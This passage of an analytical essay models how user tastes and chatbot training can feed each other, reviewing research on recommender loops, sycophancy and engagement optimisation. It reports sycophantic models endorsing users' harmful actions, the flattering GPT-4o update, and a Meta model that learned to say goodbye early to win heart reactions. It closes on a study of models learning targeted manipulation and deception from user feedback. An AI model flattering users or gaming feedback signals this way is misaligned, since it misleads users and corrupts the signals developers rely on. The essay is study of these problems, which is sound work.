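The training strength a does not appear in the condition. Stronger training makes the trait settle or run away faster, but it doesn't change which of these happens unless a is so large that each release overshoots its target and the next one overshoots in the opposite direction. Releasing models more often doesn't change the outcome either. Users would have less time to adapt to each release and less time to forget it, so e and h would shrink together and their ratio would stay the same.

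### A worked example

Let a = 0.2, c = 0.5 and h = 0.2, with the trait starting at 0 and the taste at 1. The table shows how the trait changes under a fixed taste and under two strengths of exposure.

| Release | Trait, fixed taste | Trait, e = 0.05 | Taste, e = 0.05 | Trait, e = 0.15 | Taste, e = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
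| 20 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| 50 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 14.7 | 10.2 |
| Eventually | 2 | 4 | 2 | no limit | no limit |

With e = 0.05, e/h is 0.25, which is half of c. Each unit of the trait leads to a further half unit, so the trait ends at twice its fixed-taste level. With e = 0.15, e/h is 0.75 and each unit leads to another one and a half units. The trait eventually grows by about 3% a release. Halving the strength of training would slow that growth, and doubling it would raise the growth to about 4.5%, but the trait would run away in either case.

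The three traits are almost indistinguishable for the first five releases. Even the runaway trait slows at first, growing by 0.20 in the first release and about 0.16 in the sixth, because counter-pressure builds up immediately while taste takes time to respond. After that, its increments grow. A developer who saw a trait levelling off after a few releases therefore could not conclude that the loop was harmless. The tastes separate sooner than the traits, which is a reason to measure tastes directly.

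### Amplification without runaway

Between no effect and runaway there is a wide range in which the loop enlarges a trait and then stops. Relative to its fixed-taste level, the trait ends up larger by a factor of

1/(1 − e/(hc))

In the example this factor is 2 at e = 0.05, 5 at e = 0.08 and 10 at e = 0.09. A runaway begins above e = 0.1. A tenfold increase in flattery would not count as Fisherian runaway, but users would have little reason to care about the distinction. It would also be hard to tell from a runaway while it was happening, because at e = 0.09 the trait eventually needs about 100 releases to cover half the remaining distance.

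Near the threshold, small changes in counter-pressure have large effects. Suppose a developer raises c from 0.5 to 0.6. Under a fixed taste, the trait's resting level falls by a sixth, from 2 to 1.7. At e = 0.09, it falls by two thirds, from 20 to 6.7. At the same e, lowering c from 0.5 to 0.45 would remove the resting level.

I think this middle range is the more useful prediction for AI. Runaway requires one effect to exceed another, and no one has measured either. Even a slight lasting increase in taste produces some amplification, provided that ratings pass it on to the next release.

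### Fading

Exposure can also weaken users' taste for a trait, because people get bored. With e = −0.05, this feedback holds the trait at 1.3, two thirds of the level it would reach if taste stayed fixed.

A trait can also fade because users never wanted it. Suppose a release happens to use a lot of some mannerism (z = 1) that users neither like nor dislike (y₀ = 0). If exposure has no effect on taste, about an eighth of the mannerism remains after 20 releases. With e = 0.05, users acquire a slight taste for it, which delays the decline, and a third remains. With e = 0.15, the mannerism shrinks by a fifth over five releases, returns to its starting level by the fifteenth, and then grows without limit. So in this model, a trait that users had no initial taste for can run away if it becomes common by accident and users' tastes respond strongly enough to exposure.

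### When people want a certain amount

The taste in these equations is open-ended, since a higher y always favours more of the trait. Many tastes probably have a peak. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, for instance, people rated moderately warm chatbots above very warm ones. So let y now stand for the favourite level, and let that favourite move towards whatever users have been getting:

Δz = a[(y − z) − cz]

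Δy = e(z − y) − h(y − y₀)

Ratings now push the trait up only while it is below the favourite. The favourite in turn settles between the original one and the level users experience, so it can never rise as fast as the trait. The trait always comes to rest, at

z = hy₀/(h + c(e + h))

With the same numbers as before and y₀ = 1, the trait settles at 0.67 if users' favourite level is fixed, and at 0.53 if e = 0.15. Exposure makes the trait smaller because counter-pressure keeps the chatbot a little below what users would like, users get used to that, and their favourite falls from 1 to 0.8.

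To get a runaway, users must keep wanting more than they are used to. Suppose the favourite moves towards m times the current level, where m is greater than 1. The trait then runs away if

m > (1 + c)(1 + h/e)

In the example this comes to 3.5, so users would have to adjust towards three and a half times as much flattery as they were getting, whatever that amount was. Even if they forgot their original taste completely, m would have to exceed 1.5. If users instead want a fixed amount more than usual, the trait still settles as long as there is any counter-pressure or any drift back to the original taste. If there is neither, it climbs steadily forever.

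In Nakahashi's model of courtship, a similar overshoot leads to exaggeration. But if choosers base their ideal mostly on unpopular people, the average trait can instead swing back and forth around the plain form, farther each time, somewhat like a fashion cycle.

### A published model of the whole loop

Wei and colleagues analyse a richer system, in which a model can produce many kinds of output and users can have a taste for each. They describe each output x by a list of features, such as how much an image looks like an aeroplane, a cat or a ship. A matching list, w, gives how much users currently like each feature. The reward r(x) is the overlap between the two lists and ranges from −1 to 1.

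Each new model trains on the outputs that users chose, possibly mixed with real data. If users choose from many candidates at a time, the share of output x in the next model is

p′(x) = (1 − η)·p_real(x) + η·p(x)·e^(τr(x))/Z

Here p(x) is the current share, p_real(x) is the share in the real data, and η is the fraction of the training data that comes from users' choices. The sharpness τ measures how consistently users pick the output with the higher reward, and Z makes the shares add up to one. Apart from the real-data term, the formula is the same reweighting that describes standard preference training.

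Taste then moves a small step, d, towards the average features of what the new model produces:

w′ = (1 − d)·w + d·(average features of the new outputs)

This equation has no term that returns taste to its original state. Taste can shift towards one kind of output, but its strength can't grow forever the way the preference does in Lande's runaway, because the average of the features can't exceed the largest of them.

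Without real data (η = 1), the loop can end with the model producing only one output, which could be any of them, and users' taste matching it exactly. Wei and colleagues prove that an output with a sufficient head start will take over, which they call "winner lock-in". Their proof requires a very large head start. When categories share no features, it applies only if the output already makes up more than 87.5% of what the model produces and users' taste is already close to it.

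Their experiments, which go further than the proof, used an image generator that could produce all ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. In each round, the generator made 10,000 images, a simulated user selected 5,000, and the researchers trained the generator on those for 1,000 steps. Aeroplanes began at about 10% of the output and took over within 20 rounds.

The selection equation predicts a much faster takeover. At the sharpness they used (τ = 5), one round should multiply the odds of an aeroplane by e⁵, or about 148, raising the share from 10% to 94%. The real generator presumably needed more rounds because a short period of training moves it only part of the way to the predicted share. A developer who used the equation to forecast how a commercial chatbot will change could also overestimate the speed.

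Changing tastes mostly did not cause the lock-in in these runs, because the taste for aeroplanes was at full strength from the start. It moved by only 1% of the remaining distance in each round, so about 82% of the original taste remained at the end. When Wei and colleagues made taste adapt 30 times as fast, lock-in took longer. The early outputs were mostly not aeroplanes, so exposure to them weakened the taste for aeroplanes, which recovered only as aeroplanes came to dominate the outputs.

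The loop's effect is easier to see when the starting taste is weak. Suppose the same two equations apply to only two kinds of output, aeroplanes and cats, which start in equal shares. With τ = 1 and d = 0.1, users' taste for aeroplanes initially exceeds their taste for cats by 0.1. If taste stays fixed, aeroplanes reach 73% of output after 10 rounds and 88% after 20. If taste follows the output, they reach 79% and then 99.7%, and the gap in taste grows from 0.1 to about 0.7. The changing taste has a large effect here, but little of it shows in the first ten rounds.

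Wei and colleagues prove that, with enough real data in every round, the system settles at the same point wherever it starts. Users' original taste then has no lasting influence, and their final taste matches the average output.

In the experiment with 90% real photographs, the ten classes stayed close to even from either starting taste. This fits the theorem's conclusion, but the experiment is far from meeting the theorem's condition. At τ = 5, that condition holds only if users' choices supply less than about one in ten billion of the training examples. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that it is a worst-case bound. Solving their equations for ten completely distinct classes shows that one class can stay ahead of the other nine only if users' choices supply at least 43% of the data.

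Most of the damping over 20 rounds has a simpler explanation, which is that real data limits the share of aeroplanes in the batch whatever happens to taste. If 90% of the batch is real photographs, and a tenth of those show aeroplanes, aeroplanes can't exceed 19% of the batch even if the user picks nothing else. With half the batch real, the limit is 55%, and in that experiment aeroplanes levelled off at around 50%.

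The choice of real data matters as well as the amount. Wei and colleagues wanted to keep frogs, horses, ships and trucks at 8% or more of the output. Evenly mixed real data failed to do this when it made up half of each batch, but succeeded at 80%. Real data weighted towards those four classes succeeded at 33%.

Wei and colleagues ran most settings only once, but three repeats with a different image generator gave nearly identical results, with aeroplanes at 58–59% after ten rounds. They also tested GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on news stories. When the starting taste favoured sport, sports stories exceeded 90% of its output by the tenth round. GPT-2's results were less regular than the equations predicted, and its topics were uneven even when it trained only on balanced real data.

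The more serious limitation is that the experiments had no human participants, and the rule that taste moves towards the average output is an assumption. The evidence cited for it shows that AI writing tools can alter people's opinions and prose, but does not measure how strongly people favour a trait. If people instead grew tired of aeroplanes, the rule for taste would have to change, and the same selection equation would then give a different result.

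Wei and colleagues sketch a version with several groups, each with its own taste, instead of a single collective taste, but leave its analysis for later. Each group's share of the choices stays fixed, so even this version excludes user sorting, in which enthusiasts come to supply more of the ratings as others leave.

Real chatbots also learn from one another's output. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies two models that train partly on each other's data while human tastes stay fixed. With enough real data, the models again settle at one stable point. But giving one model more human-selected data can make it match its own users' tastes less well in the long run, because this changes the other model's output, which the first model then trains on. One company's measure of user taste may therefore be affected by ratings that its competitors collected.

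### What recommender research had already found

Researchers studied a simpler form of this problem in recommender systems for years before chatbots became common. These systems, such as the ones that pick videos for social media feeds, also learn from people whose interests they may change.

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, described a user's interest in an item, μ, by

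μ′ = (1 + k)μ + b

where k and b are constants. If k is positive, interest grows exponentially each time the system shows the item. If k is between −2 and 0, interest settles. The recommender mostly determines the speed, by how often it shows the item, while the user's own response determines whether interest settles at all. Training strength has the same limited role in the two-variable model. Jiang and colleagues found that random exploration and a steady supply of new items were the best remedies.

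Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, added a recommender that learns from each response and generalises to similar items. They proved that the combined system has no stable resting point and that preferences strengthen at every step. The result depends on their assumption that users always like their favourite items slightly more than the system predicts, even after it updates its predictions. This is close to assuming that people want more than they are used to.

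They also tested a damping measure on Facebook users who had borderline nudity in more than a quarter of the videos they saw in a week. For three weeks, the system cut the scores of such videos to a tenth for about 37,000 of these users and left the scores unchanged for as many others. The first group saw fewer of these videos, and its likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%. If exposure had created a strong appetite for the videos, we might expect interactions to fall, so the result is mild evidence against a runaway here. But the experiment did not measure taste, and users saw other videos instead.

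Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022) later argued in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* that unbounded interest in one kind of content is implausible and that models of changing taste should start from known psychological effects. Their equation for mere exposure, the tendency to like what is familiar, has the same form as Wei and colleagues' rule for taste and moves taste part of the way towards whatever the system shows. They modelled hedonic adaptation, the tendency of pleasure to return to a baseline, as a steady pull like the h term above. They also modelled users who respond to whether an item is better or worse than expected. In simulations, those users' interests rose, collapsed into boredom and rose again.

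Curmei and colleagues proved that taste stays bounded under any combination of these effects. The proof relies on a fixed catalogue, which limits how extreme an item can be. A chatbot has no such catalogue and can write an answer more flattering than any it has written before. Even without that limit, the trait still settles if users' favourite level merely follows the level they get.

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, considered users whose tastes move towards items they like and away from items they dislike. If a system repeatedly shows such a user one item they mildly like, their taste eventually converges on it. High ratings are then easy to get and are weak evidence that the system served the user's original interests. Dean and Morgenstern showed that a system with a varied enough set of items can instead choose a mixture that leaves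 taste nearly unchanged.

Simulations can also appear to show a change in tastes when only the data has changed. *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2020) reports that repeated rounds of recommendation shifted the tastes recorded in users' profiles, and cautions that the shift was only in how the system represented its users.

Data from real users shows less dramatic effects than many of the models. Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West point out in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* that automated accounts that blindly follow recommendations end up with increasingly partisan, conspiratorial or false content. But records of what people actually view suggest that they reach extreme content mostly by other routes, such as links from other websites. Unlike the automated accounts, people can ignore a recommendation, and a system that learns from this may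 show them less similar content.

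## Sycophancy as a candidate

For sycophancy to run away, users' ratings must reward it, exposure must strengthen the taste for it, and counter-pressure must be too weak to contain the growth. There is good evidence that ratings reward sycophancy, at least up to a point, but only thin evidence that exposure strengthens the taste for it. Counter-pressure has failed at least once, in April 2025.

### The GPT-4o update

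OpenAI began releasing its update to GPT-4o on Thursday, 24 April 2025, and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Staff followed the early feedback, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as they wanted. Late that night they edited the system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday they started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

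In its second account, published on 2 May, OpenAI said the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. The company believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. One of the changes was the new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which can favour agreeable answers. The update therefore seems to have both encouraged flattery and weakened the signal that limited it.

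In its first account, OpenAI described the clicks as a regular part of how it teaches models to apply its guidelines, so the change was apparently in how much they counted. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, as saying that this was the first time the company had added an extra reward based on them.

OpenAI's tests missed the problem because none of the checks required for a release measured sycophancy. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but their concerns were about its tone and style, and nobody in the hands-on testing named sycophancy. OpenAI chose to go with the users' approval over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

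None of this required anyone's taste to change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main signal scores a flattering answer 0.4 points lower than a plain one, while user feedback scores it 0.6 points higher. If user feedback carries a fifth of the total weight, flattery lowers an answer's reward by 0.2 points, and training makes flattery rarer. If the developer increases that share to half, flattery adds 0.1 points and becomes more common.

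At the old weight, a change in taste could have the same effect only if users' preference for flattery grew from 0.6 to 2.1. People who used to pick the flattering answer in 65% of direct comparisons would have to pick it in 89%. That seems much less likely than a change in the weights, which OpenAI says happened.

A smaller change in taste could still have contributed. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o since May 2024, all focused on personality and helpfulness, so some of the users rating responses had used the model for almost a year. The company also noticed that more people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier. That could raise the average reward for flattery even if nobody's taste changed, because someone describing a break-up probably wants more comfort than someone fixing a spreadsheet.

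### Affirmation against disapproval

The best-known evidence that people reward sycophancy comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026). The researchers first measured how often 11 widely used models endorsed something a user had done or planned to do. The prompts were 3,027 general requests for advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and 6,560 statements describing harmful or dishonest actions.

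According to the abstract, the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". This figure is in percentage points, though news readers could easily take it to mean that a chatbot approves of 149 actions for every 100 that humans approve of. On the general requests, humans endorsed the action 39% of the time, and Cheng and colleagues labelled each model's result with its difference from that 39%. The differences averaged 48 percentage points, so the models endorsed the action about 87% of the time, or 2.2 times as often as humans did. A relative increase of 48% would have meant a rate of only 58%.

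The Reddit posts show that the increase is measured in percentage points, not relative to the human rate. Cheng and colleagues picked posts whose writers the forum had condemned, so they set the human rate at 0%. The models sided with the writer in 51% of cases, and no percentage increase on zero can produce 51. The models also endorsed 47% of the harmful actions, and the three results average to about 49.

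The 87% covers only answers that explicitly took a side. The typical model did so in 885 of its 3,027 answers, so only about a quarter of all its answers were explicit endorsements. The human comparison may be strict. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) note that the human answers came from top-voted Reddit replies and professional advice columnists, who are perhaps blunter than most people's friends.

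Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. On seven-point scales, those who talked to the affirming chatbot rated its answers 0.46 points higher for quality and were 0.61 points more willing to use it again. They also trusted it more.

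They were also more convinced that they had been right, and less willing to apologise or make amends. Participants often described the affirming chatbot as objective, fair or honest. This matters for counter-pressure, because users can only complain about a fault they notice. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are better than average* describes similar results from another set of experiments, in which people tended to see sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased.

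The main weakness of these experiments as evidence about taste is that they compared sycophantic replies with disapproving ones. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, partly because participants often read neutral replies as quiet approval. A person who would rather hear "you were right" than "you were wrong" may not want a chatbot more flattering than the one they already use.

### Adding more

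Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested whether people want more sycophancy than they get. In March 2026 they gave 1,510 US adults ten decision tasks each, drawn from a set of 30, such as how to divide savings between a safe account and a fund, or how much of $3 to send to a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either talked to a chatbot for a few minutes or went straight to their decision.

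The chatbot came in two versions. One had instructions meant to make it behave like ordinary products such as ChatGPT, and 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. The other had an extra instruction to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons, which raised the figure to 77% and made the chatbot more flattering. Half the conversations used GPT-4o and half used GPT-5.2, a newer OpenAI model.

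People liked the more sycophantic version slightly less. On five-point scales, they rated it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. There is also weak evidence that they were 1.5 percentage points less likely to ask for the same chatbot again, a choice that took effect for a few of them. All three effects are tiny compared with those of using GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o, which raised usefulness by 0.18 points and requests for the same chatbot by more than 5 percentage points. Still, if people had an open-ended taste for sycophancy, more of it should have raised the ratings.

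One possible reason is that encouragement took the place of information. After talking to the ordinary version, people who had leaned in opposite directions made more similar choices than people who had no conversation, and they made smaller errors on tasks with a correct answer. The more sycophantic version barely changed how far apart people's choices were. Someone making a decision with money at stake has a reason to notice that a chatbot is only repeating their own view.

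A third study covers a wider range of sycophancy. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. The objective version was instructed to put accuracy ahead of agreement while staying respectful. The default version had no special instructions, and the other two were instructed to be mildly or strongly sycophantic. Naveed and Fain also ran standard tests on all four. The ratings in the table are points above the objective version on five-point scales.

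| Version | Accuracy after repeated pushback | Accepted the user's framing | Respect | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 82% | 20% | – | – |
| Default | 60% | 50% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 45% | 59% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 9% | 72% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

Almost all the rise in approval is between the objective version and the default. Beyond the default, sycophancy increases steeply but ratings stay about level, and neither sycophantic version's rating differs significantly from the default's. But the instructions changed tone as well as agreement, so people may have rated the objective version lower for its tone rather than for disagreeing. With about 50 people per version, the study could also have missed a modest rise or fall in ratings beyond the default.

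### A taste with a peak

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies compare different levels of affirmation. In the live conversations, Cheng and colleagues tuned their sycophantic chatbot to endorse users about as often as leading commercial models did, so their experiment compares disapproval with roughly the present level of affirmation. Conlon and Schwardmann compare the present level with a higher one. People prefer the present level in both cases. The choice study by Ibrahim and colleagues is consistent with this, since more people picked an affirming chatbot than a neutral or a challenging one.

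This is the pattern a peaked taste would produce. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be close to the level of validation that users like best. By their figures, users preferred a chatbot with 62% supporting considerations to one with 77%. If appeal falls off equally on either side of the favourite level, that level is below the midpoint of the two, which gives a rough upper limit of about 70%.

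The ratings could instead level off because people stop noticing further flattery. On such a plateau, ratings would neither raise nor lower sycophancy, so another pressure, such as a reward for longer conversations, could raise it unopposed. Past a peak, ratings would counter that pressure by favouring less sycophancy. The small drops that Conlon and Schwardmann measured favour a peak, whereas Naveed and Fain's results fit either.

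The type of conversation may matter too. People discussing whether they wronged a friend have their self-image at stake, which is rarely true when they are choosing a savings account. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy could affect choices more when self-image is at stake, and their experiment had no topic as personal as the ones people brought to Cheng and colleagues. People might still welcome stronger affirmation on such personal topics, but none of these studies tested that.

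A single peak might also combine several tastes. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) separates three facets of perceived sycophancy. Perceived excitement was associated with favourable opinions of the chatbot and obsequiousness with unfavourable ones, while the results for uncritical agreement were ambiguous. Sun and Wang (2025) examined agreement and flattery separately and, according to Conlon and Schwardmann, found that agreement raised trust when it came without flattery.

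Suppose users have an open-ended taste for agreement but dislike fawning language. If a developer increased both together, as Conlon and Schwardmann's instruction did, ratings could stay flat or fall. But training on ratings could remove the fawning while agreement continued to rise, and the result would look like an improvement to many users. A study under way at MIT draws a similar distinction. LaMontagne reports in *AI Sycophancy* that the researchers are varying both how far a chatbot bends its facts towards the user's beliefs and how much it flatters and reassures, to see how people respond.

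If users' taste for sycophancy does have a single peak, a runaway becomes much harder, because their favourite level would have to rise faster than sycophancy itself. Repeating Conlon and Schwardmann's comparison with the same two chatbots in later years would show whether that level is changing. If it were rising, people's slight preference for the ordinary version would shrink and then reverse.

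People also differ in how much flattery they like, so the average peak is a poor guide to those who want the most. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI promised to let users choose among several default personalities because, it said, no single default can suit everyone. If users can set the level themselves, those with the strongest taste for flattery will get the most of it. Taste and trait will then covary across users, which cannot happen with a single default. If the company trained each personality on the ratings of those who chose it, each would drift towards its own users' favourite level. With fixed, peaked tastes, the drift would stop there, leaving some personalities far more flattering than any single default.

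### Sycophancy across releases

If the loop were running away, newer models should be more sycophantic than older ones. Conlon and Schwardmann tested this by sending the same 60 opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. In each model's first replies, they counted the considerations that supported the user's leaning and those that opposed it.

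Every model gave more support than opposition. The earliest few were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones, but sycophancy has risen only slightly since 2024, and that rise could easily be chance. Even if the rise is real, at that rate models would take about ten more years to reach the level of the experiment's more sycophantic chatbot. Ratings of agreement and flattery showed no significant trend either.

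This is the most direct evidence against a runaway so far, though it has gaps. Conlon and Schwardmann counted the roughly one quarter of replies that contained no considerations on either side as evenly balanced, which pulls every model's score towards neutral. They also gave all the models a system prompt they had written themselves, whereas companies write their own for their products. Because the survey covered models available in 2026, it could not include versions that developers had withdrawn, such as the GPT-4o update.

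A flat trend also doesn't show what kept sycophancy level. Users may have stopped rewarding further sycophancy, or companies may have pushed back harder. After April 2025, for example, OpenAI said it was adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. If companies did push back harder, users' taste for sycophancy could have kept growing while the trait stayed level.

Few comparable measurements exist for models released after the spring of 2026. In tests Naveed and Fain published in November, GPT-5.4-mini, without any special instructions, agreed with users' stated views 72–80% of the time on two-option questions, where a model unaffected by those views would average 50%. When a user said they really liked a poem, an argument or a piece of mathematical work, its feedback became more positive in 95% of the cases where there was a difference. But these figures describe one small model,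 and the tests differ from Conlon and Schwardmann's, so they don't show whether the trend continued.

### A liking that came first

Sensory bias explains most of this evidence more simply than Fisherian runaway does. On this account, people already enjoyed affirmation, and training on their ratings produced chatbots that supply it, much as female platyfish liked swords, which males of their species had never grown. There is little doubt that people enjoyed affirmation before chatbots existed. *Alignment Without Understanding* points out that researchers had long studied flattery and ingratiation between people before turning to AI.

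If sensory bias fully explains why users like affirmation, newcomers should like it as much as experienced users do, whereas in a runaway experienced users should like it more. Cheng and colleagues tested whether participants' traits, including how much they used AI, changed the effect of sycophancy on their ratings of the chatbot. They found no significant difference for any trait, so heavy AI users did not show a detectably stronger preference for the affirming version.

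That is only modest evidence against an exposure effect. An experiment designed to find a main effect can easily miss a difference between groups of users, and someone who uses AI all day to write code may encounter little flattery. People who like affirmation may also use chatbots more, though that would tend to produce a difference between heavy and light users even if exposure had no effect. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, which assigned chatbots at random, the sycophantic chatbot's advantage over the neutral one appeared early and did not keep growing.

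Another experiment by Cheng and colleagues suggests that people's liking for affirming replies is not specific to AI. Although AI wrote all the replies, the researchers told some participants that a person had written them and others that an AI had. Participants again rated affirming replies higher, and they also gave higher ratings when they thought a person had written the reply.

The history of the models is also consistent with fixed user tastes. Sycophancy rose in the early releases and then levelled off, as the trait does in the two-equation model when exposure has no effect. A feedback loop that amplified sycophancy somewhat and then settled would produce much the same pattern, so the levelling off is evidence against a continuing runaway but not against limited feedback.

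Experienced users may even be growing resistant to flattery. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the ordinary chatbot moved people who used AI at least weekly further from their initial leanings than it moved less frequent users. The frequent users may have learned to discount the agreeable parts of an answer, or they may ask better questions. Such resistance would lead to chase-away selection only if experienced users came to demand stronger flattery, not if they had stopped responding to it.

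## Engagement and companionship as a candidate

Someone who has learned to discount a chatbot's flattery may still open it every evening. A count of return visits would capture that habit, but thumbs-up clicks mostly would not. Engagement signals could therefore keep reinforcing a trait after ratings had stopped doing so. Companionship, the use of a chatbot for friendship or emotional support, is the natural place to look for this effect because users visit for the conversation itself.

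### What a return visit measures

A rating mostly reflects how much a user likes a chatbot, while a return visit reflects how much they want it. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, some participants came to want their chatbot more while liking it less. A developer guided by such users' ratings would move away from the kind of chatbot they had been using, but one guided by their visits would move towards it.

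Returning to a chatbot also doesn't require users to judge it. To rate an answer, people have to stop and decide what they think of it, and few bother. According to *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, users of Meta's chatbot leave a Love reaction on about one message in a thousand. But developers can record how long every conversation lasts and whether each user comes back. This gives them far more data, but the behaviour they record has many causes. For example, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) found in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* that delaying each reply by one second shortened conversations by 3%.

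### Heavy users count for more

Suppose nine in ten of a chatbot's users send 5 messages a week and pick a warm answer over a plain one 50% of the time. The other tenth send 100 messages a week and pick the warm answer 80% of the time. The warm answer wins 53% of comparisons if every user counts equally, but 71% if every message does, because the heavy users send more than two thirds of the messages.

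In general, if t is a user's taste and u is how much they use the chatbot,

use-weighted taste = average taste + Cov(u, t) / average use

This is the selection part of the Price equation again, applied to users instead of answers. In the example, the covariance term adds about 18 percentage points even though no one's taste changes. If a warmer release then led the heavy users to send twice as many messages, the warm answer would win 74% of the time, but no sorting of users could raise that above the enthusiasts' own 80%.

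The covariance can also be negative. If the heaviest users are programmers who want terse answers, weighting by use makes the average taste for warmth look weaker than it is. How much heavy users count also depends on the measure. When a company counts the share of users who return on a given day, someone who sends 500 messages counts no more than someone who sends one.

Use can be extremely uneven. Irvine and colleagues work with Chai Research, whose app lets people chat with bots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. On one day in October 2022, the app recorded 531,044 conversations. Half had ten messages or fewer, while about 0.1% had more than 5,000. Those 500 or so conversations must have contained at least about as many messages as the shortest 265,000 combined. The company's training data included each conversation once for every reply the bot gave, so a conversation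 with 500 replies supplied a hundred times as many examples as one with five.

The people who count most in measures of engagement may also be the ones the chatbot serves worst. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that longer daily use of ChatGPT was associated with worse outcomes, as was seeing the AI as a friend. These are correlations, and people who are already struggling may simply use ChatGPT more.

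### Training and selecting on engagement

Irvine and colleagues trained a small reward model for the Chai app to predict whether a user would keep talking after a given reply. They left the bot itself unchanged. For each response, the bot generated four candidate replies, and the app showed the one with the highest score.

For 30 days, each group of new users talked to a chatbot that used one of three versions of the reward model or none. One version predicted whether the user would continue the conversation, another whether the user would accept the reply without asking for a different one, and the third whether both would happen.

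| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The version that lengthened conversations most raised retention least, though the retention figures have margins of about 4.5 points either way. Asking for a different reply is a deliberate judgment, much like a thumbs-down, so this result counts against the idea that behaviour without judgment is always the stronger signal. Star ratings are also deliberate judgments, but a reward model trained to predict the top rating had no clear effect on conversation length. Users gave that rating to 84% of the replies they rated.

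Chai's experiment covers only one step of a loop, because the researchers selected among a fixed bot's replies and did not train a new bot on the results. They planned to close the loop with a "data fly-wheel", retraining the bot and the reward model in turn on the latest conversations. *CharacterFlywheel* has since carried out much of that plan.

Meta's researchers used a rating, but they chose it for its link to engagement. They compared how well several kinds of feedback predicted whether new users would still be active in their second week. A rise of ten percentage points in a user's share of Love reactions was associated with 8% higher odds of staying, compared with 5% for thumbs-up clicks. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, giving predicted Love reactions a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 and keeping the weights for helpfulness and safety fixed. They tested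 each version on at least a million live prompts.

| Weight on Love | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The replies became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. Love reactions increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Safety scores fell somewhat. The 28% increase in Love reactions was small in absolute terms, from 10 to about 13 per 10,000 messages.

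The goodbyes are an example of a hitchhiking trait. People often leave a heart as they end a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. The model learned to say goodbye, sometimes repeatedly to a user who had not finished, and it asked about half as many follow-up questions. Meta's researchers had picked the signal because it predicted retention, but it trained the model to end conversations early. They suspected this could reduce long-term engagement, and the live results they report measure Love reactions, not retention.

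At OpenAI, engagement affected which models the company released. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), published in The New York Times, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. The company began tracking hourly, daily, weekly and monthly use in early 2023, over some internal objections. By April 2025, daily and weekly return rates had become an important measure of success. Four employees said that the candidate for that month's GPT-4o update, known internally as HH, stood out in live tests because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

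That test cannot separate liking from wanting, because HH won on both. GPT-4o's appeal also came from more than return rates. According to *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, a Wall Street Journal article, OpenAI trained the model partly on side-by-side choices that ChatGPT offered users millions of times a day.

### Susceptible users

An average taste, weighted or not, may be a poor guide to how a chatbot treats particular people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when only a few users reward harmful answers. In each of several rounds, they had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, talk with simulated users, then retrained it on the users' positive or negative feedback, which another language model supplied.

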